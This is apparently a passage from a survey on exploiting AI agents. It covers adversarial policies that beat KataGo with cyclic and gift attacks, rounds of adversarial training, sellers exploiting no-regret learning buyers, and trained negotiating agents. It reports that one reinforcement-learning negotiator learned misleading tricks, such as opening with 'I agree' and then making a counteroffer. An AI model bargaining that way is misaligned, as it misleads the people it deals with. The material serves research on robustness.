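Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount prevents the attack. The attack's win rates are only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

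The exploiter beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. A ranking based on games between good players would not have revealed KataGo's weakness, because good players do not normally play like the exploiter.

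At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that won 90% of its Go games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits of search.

### The ring that KataGo thinks is safe

The second exploiter wins by getting KataGo to form a closed loop of stones. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's loop from outside. KataGo can still save the loop by capturing the small group inside, which would give the loop new liberties, but it plays elsewhere. The exploiter then fills the loop's last liberty and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

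KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the loop. Go players call the loop a cyclic group, and the exploit is known as the cyclic attack.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack by studying the exploiter's games and then played it without a computer's help. He beat a leading KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a collection of his matches. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

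Pelrine didn't need to know KataGo's exact probabilities, because the weakness is a general misjudgement that he could set up deliberately. Other programs have it too. Without further training, the same exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. People have also used the cyclic attack against those programs and several others.

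### Practising on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the exploiter won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

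Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this defence would work with more training, and also tested two other defences. KataGo's December 2023 network had been trained on such positions for a year, and its May 2024 network for about seventeen months.

| KataGo network | Exploiter | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
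| December 2023 | gift attack | 91% | | |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | cyclic attack with a larger ring | | 75% | 56% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly offers the exploiter two stones, apparently because it predicts that it will capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the exploiter arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. In a comment on the researchers' post *Beyond the Board*, Wu calls the attack a blind spot only two or three moves deep. That would explain why additional search helps more against the gift attack than against the cyclic one.

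In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the first two attacks in the table to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games, down from a 91% win rate, and the retrained cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the third exploiter, starting from an earlier one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It reached the results in the last row after only 293 more GPU-days of training.

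The training had some benefit. The exploiter in the second row always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because the training had left fewer variants that worked. But KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger. An amateur who understands one cyclic attack can defend against all of them by capturing the group inside.

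### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the exploiter. They started with the original cyclic exploiter and the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that exploiter. A new exploiter then trained against the improved defender.

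With enough search, each defender learned to beat the exploiter it had practised against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against the latest exploiter. Agents in plain self-play can forget how to counter old attacks, but the defender didn't, because its training data still included games from every earlier round.

The table shows how often the final defender lost. Two of its opponents were new exploiters that had never played against any earlier defender.

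| Opponent of the final defender | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploiter from the ninth round | | 59% | 42% |
| fresh exploiter, from an early non-cyclic version | 81% | 4% | |
| fresh exploiter, from the original cyclic version | 91% | 5% | |
| KataGo's 2022 network, with as many visits as the defender | | 66% | |

The defence made the program worse at ordinary Go. In the last row, the defender lost about two thirds of its games to the network it had started from.

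All the exploiters used cyclic attacks, even the one whose starting version did not. That exploiter leaves many of its own stones open to capture and threatens to cut the ring at one point. The defender protects that point instead of capturing a stone, and loses the whole ring on the next move. The exploiters from the nine rounds differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences subtle to a human, but the defender often failed when such details changed.

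At 4,096 visits, the fresh exploiters won only 4% and 5% of games against the defender, while the exploiter from the ninth round won 59%. Testing with the fresh exploiters alone would have made the defender look safe. The exploiters from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds had also done badly against their defenders, but the ninth-round exploiter beat all of those defenders too. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker exploiters had got stuck on poor versions of the attack.

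A lack of progress in training is also hard to interpret. The original cyclic exploiter improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against KataGo playing with a lot of search. Progress also depends on the starting point. An exploiter that began as a copy of KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps, even though it was far stronger than a random network.

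### What attack and defence cost

Exploitability is as crude a measure for Go as for chess, because a single losing line of play is enough to maximise it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computation it takes to train an opponent that usually wins. Training another program as strong as the defender would be enough to win half the games, so they look for attacks that need only a small fraction of the computation used to train the defender. Any figure they find is an upper limit on the computation required, because a more efficient attack may exist.

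By this measure, the ninth-round exploiter took 26% as much computation to train as the final defender, and the fresh exploiter that won 81% of games at 512 visits took 5%. These percentages count all the computation that went into the defender, including the 21,681 GPU-days KataGo had needed to learn Go. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days to train the defenders and 4,109 to train the exploiters they practised against. The fresh exploiter took 1,401 GPU-days, about a third as much as these rounds, so attacking still took less computation than defending, but the difference is much smaller than when KataGo's original training is counted.

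Over all nine rounds, including the final exploiter, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defenders. Defending against a known attack therefore takes little compute compared with finding it. In the third round, for example, the defender needed 10 GPU-days to beat an exploiter that had taken 439. But the defender can't resist an attack until it has practised against it, so someone has to spend the compute to find that attack first, and an opponent needs only one variant that the defender hasn't practised against.

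Ways to find attacks with less compute would also help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which an agent makes mistakes, without training an opponent. It works with any kind of agent. A designer would still need to check whether an opponent could create those situations in a real game.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an even simpler attacker, against models that learn a board game by predicting sequences of moves. At each turn, the attacker tries every legal move and plays the one most likely to make the model reply with an illegal move. This requires no training. However, the attack tests whether the model has learned the rules, and because it looks only one reply ahead, it would probably miss a trap like KataGo's ring, which takes many moves to build.

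### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs mostly use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large loops. For instance, a network that adds up liberties by passing information from stone to stone could count the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. Consistent with this, KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that Go networks are generally weak in fights between very large groups, and that networks with few layers are weaker still.

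Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program from scratch by self-play, using a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. After retraining, the original cyclic exploiter beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even before retraining, when it had never played this program, the exploiter won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

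The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, though one may still make it worse. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs. The average probability of the cyclic attack succeeding fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues note that this test used existing cyclic positions from Wang and colleagues. KataGo's repaired networks had also done well against known attacks before somebody trained a new exploiter against them.

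### Why the weakness persists

Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same strength and judgement may never give a program a reason to explore cyclic groups. Wu similarly writes that ordinary fights between large groups come up often in self-play but cyclic groups are rare, so the network has too little data to learn them.

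CFR also neglects some positions, but an opponent loses at least as much by reaching them as it gains there. KataGo's training doesn't guarantee this, and the exploiter loses less while the ring is being built than it gains by capturing it.

The evidence that self-play caused these failures is indirect, because every program that failed had learned in much the same way, and nobody in these studies trained a strong Go program by a different method. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. suggest training with a league, PSRO or the method behind DeepNash.

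Self-play also cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly a fifth of the defender's games in the nine-round experiment were against cyclic exploiters, and it still lost to new variants. Wu thinks networks need many examples of each kind of position, whereas people can grasp the idea from a few. He points out that players often look at the four points diagonal to an eye (an enclosed empty point that helps keep a group alive) to judge whether it is secure. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for a loop. A person can learn the exception, while a network may apply the usual pattern wherever its training data don't contradict it.

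Another possibility is that nine exploiters were too few. Once an exploiter finds one variant that wins, its training doesn't push it to find others, so each round may have prepared the defender for only one kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Wu is less hopeful, because ring size, liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups combine in so many ways that some combinations will always be missing.

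Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. KataGo has also added experimental support for training transformers, according to its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. By August, the Go analysis service AI Sensei had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network. Its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was much weaker than KataGo's, but its losses are a good reason to train a new exploiter against the new network before assuming that it is safe.

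## Beyond two-player zero-sum games: selling to a buyer that learns

In two-player poker, StarCraft II and Go, whatever one player wins the other loses, and a strategy with zero exploitability secures the game's value against anyone. That guarantee disappears when a third player joins or when both sides can gain from a deal. Low regret also protects an agent less in these games. For example, a seller can take almost all the gains from trade with some learning buyers by using a price schedule fixed before the first round, without training an exploiter.

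### Equilibrium strategies with three players

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others, so the payoffs always sum to zero.

If everyone flips a fair coin, each player averages 0 and nobody gains by switching. If everyone always shows heads, nobody gains by switching either, because a player who showed tails would lose 2. But if two players always show heads and the third flips a coin, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average, even though all three play exact equilibrium strategies.

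The coin flipper could learn to show heads. But if the other two players secretly agree on a random gesture before each round, the third loses 1 per round on average whatever they do. No strategy guarantees the 0 that every player gets in equilibrium, so the game has no value to measure exploitability against. Ganzfried's extension of the measure considers only one player changing strategy at a time. It is therefore zero when everyone flips a coin, even though two players acting together could win an average of 1 per round from the third.

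Facebook AI illustrates the problem of multiple equilibria with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but players can space themselves equally in infinitely many ways. If three players each follow a different equilibrium and choose 12, 1 and 6 on a clock face, the first two end up one hour apart instead of four.

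Equilibria are also harder to find. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one even in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one if you add a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two. CFR is no longer guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. With three players, it came close to one in Kuhn poker but not in Leduc poker, according to *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018).

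### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It built a base strategy through eight days of self-play, which would have cost about $144 at market rates, and improved on that strategy by searching during play. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, playing five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It also beat Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it.

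Pluribus has no guarantee like the one that CFR gives in two-player games. It played well against skilled people who each tried to win for themselves, but those matches don't show how much five opponents could win by working together against it. In three-player Kuhn poker, which is small enough to solve, an agent that played an exact equilibrium strategy also did well against its opponents, though it had no such guarantee either.

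### A seller who plans and a buyer who learns

Unlike poker, trade can also benefit both sides. If a buyer values an item at more than it costs the seller, both can gain from a sale, and both miss out if they fail to agree. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item to the same buyer in each of $T$ rounds. The buyer's value for the item changes from round to round, and only the buyer sees it. The seller knows how often each value occurs and can change the rules of sale at any time.

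The buyer chooses its bids with a low-regret learning rule, meaning that for each value it might place on the item, it does nearly as well as it would have done with the best single bid. This is a plausible model of real bidders, since Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers on Bing behave largely as if they learned this way.

Many standard learning rules are also mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an option whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Formally, if an option trails another by more than $\gamma T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, the rule chooses it with probability at most $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. One common mean-based rule is multiplicative weights, which gives higher probability to options that have done better so far.

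In Braverman and colleagues' example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth 600 to the buyer in total. A seller who charges 1/4 sells in every round and earns 300. A seller who charges 1/2 sells in half the rounds, and one who charges 1 sells in a quarter of them, so each also earns 300. No other fixed price earns more.

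The seller instead offers two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, at a price of 0 for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the other 600. For each value, the buyer keeps a running total for each bid and makes the bid with the higher total.

| Item's value | Rounds with this value | Items received free | Items bought for 1 | Buyer's surplus | Surplus from the best single bid |
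|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 on each of 300 free items, for a total of 75. It then loses 3/4 on each purchase, so its total is back to zero after 100 purchases, and it bids 0 from round 800 on. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 75 in the first half and then loses 1/2 on each purchase, so its total reaches zero only in the last round. The seller earns 400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn, and the buyer has no regret.

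The buyer doesn't end up worse off than if it had never bid, because a rule with low regret always does nearly as well as bidding 0 throughout. A money pump would leave the buyer with a loss, whereas here the seller only wins back the surplus it gave away earlier.

As Braverman and colleagues point out, the buyer cannot know in round 601 whether the high price is permanent or an exception. Its behaviour looks foolish to someone who knows the schedule.

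The seller's extra 100 also need not come from the buyer. The buyer keeps a surplus of 150, the same as at a fixed price of 1/2. The seller gains by selling 400 items in rounds when the buyer values them at 1/4, which the buyer would not have bought at a price of 1/2. Compared with a fixed price of 1/4, which would have left the buyer 300, the buyer loses 150. In a zero-sum game, the agent's loss would exactly equal the opponent's extra winnings. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can ever benefit from using a learning rule that the seller can exploit.

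### Taking almost the whole surplus

With more options, the seller can take nearly all of the 600. Each option has three phases. A buyer who chooses it at first pays nothing and gets nothing, then gets the item for free, and finally pays 1 for the item in every round until the end. The phase with the free item starts later in each successive option.

When an option starts to charge, it has the highest running total because of its free phase, so the buyer keeps paying until a later, still-free option overtakes it. The totals include what each option would have earned the buyer if chosen, so a new option can build up a lead while the buyer is still using an old one. Braverman and colleagues time the phases so that a buyer who values the item at $v$ pays in about a fraction $v$ of each stage's rounds. Since the price is 1, the average payment per round is about $v$, the item's full value to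 the buyer.

The schedule does not depend on how often each value occurs, and the seller never has to react to the buyer's bids. According to Braverman and colleagues' formula, 59 options are enough for the seller to take 90% of the buyer's total value if there are enough rounds.

The scheme needs a buyer who will bid more than the item is worth. Such bids never help in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, so a sensible buyer could rule them out in advance. Against that buyer, the seller can lower the price over time instead. In the example, suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400 and then costs 1/4. A buyer who values the item at 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because the total payoff from bidding 1/4 doesn't catch up until the last round.

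| Seller's scheme | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| best fixed price | 300 |
| falling price, with a buyer who never bids above the item's value | 350 |
| free for 600 rounds, then a price of 1 | 400 |
| many options with staggered free phases | close to 600 |

Solving Braverman and colleagues' linear program for this example shows that 350 is the most the seller can get if the buyer never overbids, apart from terms that become negligible over many rounds.

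### A learning rule that prevents it

Comparing the buyer's behaviour at two values reveals its mistake. When the item was worth 1/4, the buyer stopped paying after round 800. If it had done the same when the item was worth 1/2, it would have gained 75 from free items and lost 25 on purchases, for a surplus of 50 instead of 0. The seller would have earned 300, the same as from a fixed price.

Braverman and colleagues build this comparison into the learning rule. The buyer runs a separate copy of a low-regret rule for each value, and each copy can choose a bid or choose to act as the buyer would if the item were worth some smaller amount. Low regret then also means that the buyer could not have done much better by always acting as if the item were worth a particular smaller amount.

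A seller facing this buyer can earn no more per round than the best fixed price would earn, apart from a term that vanishes over time. The proof turns the history of sales into a one-round auction in which the buyer reports its value. Since the buyer would have gained almost nothing by acting as if its value were lower, it has almost no reason to report a lower value in this auction. The economist Roger Myerson had proved that setting the best fixed price earns the seller the most in such an auction. With several buyers who use a similar rule, the seller can do no better than to repeat Myerson's optimal one-round auction.

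### What a planner can win in other games

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the question to any two-player game with finitely many actions. One player, the planner, knows that the other is a learner with low regret. The paper's benchmark is the game's Stackelberg value, the most the planner could earn by publicly committing to one strategy, possibly mixed, and letting the learner play a best response to it. This is at least as much as the planner gets in any Nash equilibrium.

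Under mild conditions, the planner can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any learner with low regret, simply by playing its Stackelberg strategy (adjusted slightly to break ties) every time. The fixed price plays this part in the sales example. Against a mean-based learner, the planner can sometimes earn much more, as in this game of Deng and colleagues, with their small parameter set to 0.01 and the planner's payoff first:

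| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants bottom-right, where its payoff is 2. But if it commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, which gives the planner −2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

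Suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total payoff so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the planner can then do better by playing top for the first half and bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Planner | Learner | Planner's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | top | left | 0 | 0.01 |
| 501–505 | bottom | left | 0 | −1 |
| 506–1,000 | bottom | right | 2 | 0 |

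By round 500, the middle column has a total of −500. It gains 1 in every later round but doesn't reach 0 until the end, so the learner never plays it. The planner wins 990. The learner finishes with 0, and no single column would have done better, so its ordinary regret is 0. But its swap regret is 495, because middle would have earned 1 in every round in which the learner played the right column.

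Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has low swap regret, no planner can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from vanishing terms. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the column the learner played. In each group, the planner played some mixture of rows, and low swap regret means that the learner's column was nearly a best response to that mixture. The planner could have committed to the same mixture, so its average payoff in each group is at most about the Stackelberg value.

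Low ordinary regret is enough in two special cases. When the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, and low regret secures the learner its share. When the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from swapping both actions at once is the sum of the gains from replacing each with the other.

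Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that low swap regret is necessary as well. If a learning rule ever has a swap regret of $R$, there is a game in which a planner earns $R/2$ more in total than the Stackelberg value allows. In that game, the planner reproduces the payoffs that led to the regret and earns half of what the learner would have gained by swapping:

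$$u_P(i, j) = \tfrac12\big[u_L(i, \pi(j)) - u_L(i, j)\big]$$

Here $u_P$ and $u_L$ are the planner's and learner's payoffs, $i$ and $j$ are their actions, and $\pi(j)$ is the best substitute for $j$. If the planner commits to a strategy and the learner best-responds, the learner can't gain by swapping actions, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0. The planner's payoffs are half of what an observer would win by taking Nau and McCardle's side bets against the learner, so the planner plays the observer's role in this game.

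### Private information

The seller in Braverman and colleagues' first scheme could exploit the buyer because the buyer had private information. Without it, low ordinary regret should have been enough to protect the buyer, which had only two bids. The buyer had no swap regret at any of its three values, but the seller still earned 400 instead of 300. When the item was worth 1/2, for instance, the buyer bid 1 in every round and ended with 0, and swapping every bid of 1 for a bid of 0 would also have given 0.

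Mansour and colleagues show that, in general, running a separate low-swap-regret rule for each piece of private information does not cap the planner's winnings. Their solution compares whole plans, each specifying a bid for every value. In rounds 801 to 1,200, the buyer's plan was to bid 0 when the item was worth 1/4 and 1 otherwise. Replacing that plan with one that bid 1 only when the item was worth 1 would have saved the buyer 1/2 in each of 100 rounds. The buyer therefore has a regret of 50 over plans, although it has none at any single value.

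The same mixed plan can be written as many different mixtures of pure plans. Mansour and colleagues' measure, polytope swap regret, uses the mixture that gives the learner the least regret. They prove that low polytope swap regret limits the planner to the Stackelberg value of the game with private information. They conjecture that low polytope swap regret is also necessary for this limit, but prove only that a weaker condition is necessary.

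The running time and regret bound of Mansour and colleagues' algorithm for this protection both grow with the number of pure plans, which is $10^{10}$ with 10 actions and 10 possible values. They conjecture that some exponential growth is unavoidable. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that games with several decisions in sequence, such as poker, need stronger conditions than low swap regret, and that even where low swap regret is sufficient, the planner's extra winnings can take a very long time to disappear.

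### How hard it is to plan, and to defend together

The best plan against a learner can be difficult to compute, even for a planner who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend a 2025 result by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman on multiplicative weights. They prove that for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP. This result concerns the hardest games and gives a buyer little protection, because Braverman and colleagues' schedule is simple to compute and takes nearly all of the buyer's value.

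In a two-player zero-sum game, the planner can simply play a best response to the learner's current strategy in every round. But its total winnings above the value of the game cannot exceed the learner's regret, so its average excess per round falls to zero.

Several learners facing one planner are harder to protect than a single learner. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms in a marketplace whose owner sees all their data. They call a set of algorithms jointly non-manipulable if the owner cannot gain in the long run by varying its strategy instead of repeating a single one. With one learner, a low-regret rule achieves this exactly when it has low swap regret. With several, the owner may still profit by varying its strategy even if every seller has low swap regret.

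The difficulty is that the sellers choose their actions independently. Their moves may still be correlated over many rounds, for example if two of them both play one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds. Low swap regret for each seller does not rule out such patterns. If the sellers shared private random numbers, they could act as a single learner, but competitors may not trust one another, and regulations often restrict what they can share.

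Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness. These algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The researchers prove that this computational difficulty is unavoidable, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist for all games. If one seller abandons the scheme, an extended version still gives each of the others low swap regret, but it no longer guarantees that the owner cannot manipulate them together.

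### Low regret can still mean a bad deal

Even when its guarantees hold in full, low swap regret only limits the planner to what it could get by committing to a strategy first, which can be nearly all of the surplus. Suppose the item is worth 1/2 to the buyer in every round, and the seller knows this and always charges 0.49. Buying earns the buyer 0.01 and refusing earns nothing, so any rule with low regret will soon buy in almost every round. The buyer then has almost no swap regret, but the seller keeps 98% of the surplus, and no other plan could earn the seller much more.

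In Braverman and colleagues' example, private information protected the buyer from this. The seller could not tell when the item was worth 1, so a fixed price of 1/4 or 1/2 left the buyer some surplus.

A buyer with a known value could refuse to pay 0.49 and hold out for a lower price, but each refusal would add 0.01 to its regret. Regret measures each decision against the alternatives at the prices the seller actually charged, so it doesn't include any gain from lower prices that refusing might bring about later.

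## Negotiating and trading agents trained against counterparts

Regret does not count the better prices that a refusal might bring, but an agent that bargains many times can learn when to refuse. Researchers have trained agents to do this in small games and market simulations, and since 2025 they have mostly used language models.

An agent can do badly in a trade for several reasons. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $50 for a lamp and the seller would accept $30. A buyer who settles at $48 has bargained poorly but still gains $2. A buyer who pays $60 because the seller invented a shortage has been deceived. A buyer who pays $5 to swap the lamp for another, and later $5 to swap back, has inconsistent preferences and loses $10 even if nobody lies to it. Learning to avoid one of these mistakes may not help an agent avoid the others.

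### Early systems

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging typed messages. Each agent had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. They first trained a neural network to imitate people, using 5,808 dialogues. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

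The researchers then trained the network further by reinforcement learning, using the points it earned as the reward. They call this self-play, but the partner was a frozen copy of the imitation network, because when both networks kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. They also tried having the program plan ahead by writing 10 candidates for each message, simulating five endings of the conversation for each candidate, and sending the one with the best average result.

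| Program | Score against the imitation network (program, partner) | Deals reached | Score against people (program, person) | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the program's score against the frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues explain that people, unlike the simulated partner, often preferred no deal, which scored zero, to giving in to a stubborn partner. The program also learned tricks that suited its training partner, such as repeating the same demand in new words or beginning a message with "I agree" and then making a counteroffer.

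The program in the last row earned more than the people it negotiated with, but less than the imitation network had earned from people. It came out ahead by lowering its partners' scores more than its own. That would be an improvement in poker, where only the difference between the players counts, but in this game it left both sides worse off. No division of the items could make an agent lose points, so the study measured only how well the program bargained.

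Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used an opponent that kept learning. A market maker offers to buy an asset slightly below its current price and to sell it slightly above, and earns the difference when traders accept both offers. The danger is holding a large stock when the price falls. In the simulation, the agent's expected gain in one step is

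$$f = \lambda^+(\delta^+ + b) + \lambda^-(\delta^- - b) + bH$$

Here $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ are the distances of its buying and selling offers from the current price, $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are the rates at which traders accept them, $b$ is the price's drift, and $H$ is the number of units the agent holds, which is negative if it has sold units it must buy back. The adversary chose the drift, the rate at which traders arrived, and their sensitivity to price, all within fixed limits. It could see the agent's holding, and it gained whatever the agent lost.

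The adversary learned to exploit the last term by pushing the price as fast as the limits allowed, down when the agent held stock and up when it owed stock. An agent that kept 10 units through a whole episode would lose 50 on them on average this way, compared with a typical profit of about 67.

The table compares agents trained under different conditions. Spooner and Savani tested all of them in the same market with no adversary.

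| Who set the market conditions in training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation of wealth | Standard deviation of final holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (fixed conditions) | 67.0 | 12.0 | 7.55 |
| chance, anew in each episode | 66.7 | 11.8 | 7.14 |
| adversary, drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 2.14 |
| adversary, arrival of traders only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 7.76 |
| adversary, all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.94 |

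Training against the full adversary reduced the agent's average wealth by about 3% and the variation in that wealth by 44%. The agent learned to hold little stock although its reward had no term for risk. Spooner and Savani also made an agent cautious by subtracting a penalty for holding stock from its reward. That agent had about the same variation in wealth, earned 63.4 on average, and set its buying and selling prices further apart.

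An adversary that controlled only the arrival of traders didn't help. Its best move was to keep traders away, which lowered the agent's profit but did not make holding stock more expensive. An exploiter can train a weakness out of an agent only if the exploiter's moves can take advantage of that weakness.

After training, Spooner and Savani held each side's strategy fixed and trained the other side to respond to it. Neither side found a better strategy, which suggests that the pair was close to an equilibrium. This is a stronger test than a match against a new opponent, but the learning algorithm could miss a better response, and the test covers only what the simulated adversary could do. Later researchers changed both the adversary and the agent. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), Gašperov and Kostanjčar in 2021 trained an adversary that shifts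 the agent's quoted prices directly. *Robust Market Making* (2025) studies an agent that may decline to quote. Such an agent could avoid all losses by declining every trade, but it would earn nothing.

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and coordinate their moves. It combines a language model with a separate planning algorithm and plays at a human level. Its designers didn't rely on self-play alone because Cicero had to work with human partners, and agents that practise only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that people don't share. Similarly, players in the Lemonade Stand game can each follow a different equilibrium. Cicero's success with human partners doesn't show how much a dedicated opponent could win by exploiting it.

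### Self-play with language models

Unlike Cicero, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used games with the aim of improving a language model's general reasoning. The model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, and learned from whether each side won, drew or lost. Scoring the negotiation this way makes it zero-sum, so an agent gains nothing from a deal that benefits both sides equally. After training on all three games, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%.

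The study also shows what the training did for bargaining. The researchers tested each model against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had not met in training:

| Model | Wins at negotiation | Wins at a deception game outside the training |
|---|---|---|
| base model, before any training on games | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| trained on negotiation only | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| trained on all three games | 33.2% | 84.0% |
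| instruction-tuned model, no training on games | 46.2% | 75.5% |

The skill carried over to an unseen opponent, and even to an unseen game. But the negotiation specialist lost more games than it won against Gemini, and an instruction-tuned model bargained better without this practice. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to follow the rules and give a usable answer, which instruction tuning also teaches.

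For comparison, the researchers trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5%, but its gains on the reasoning tests levelled off. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that it was exploiting that opponent's habits. The self-play model won 51% to 52% of its games against a copy from 16 training steps earlier, which they present as evidence that the challenge keeps growing. This is weak evidence, because an agent that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy of itself.

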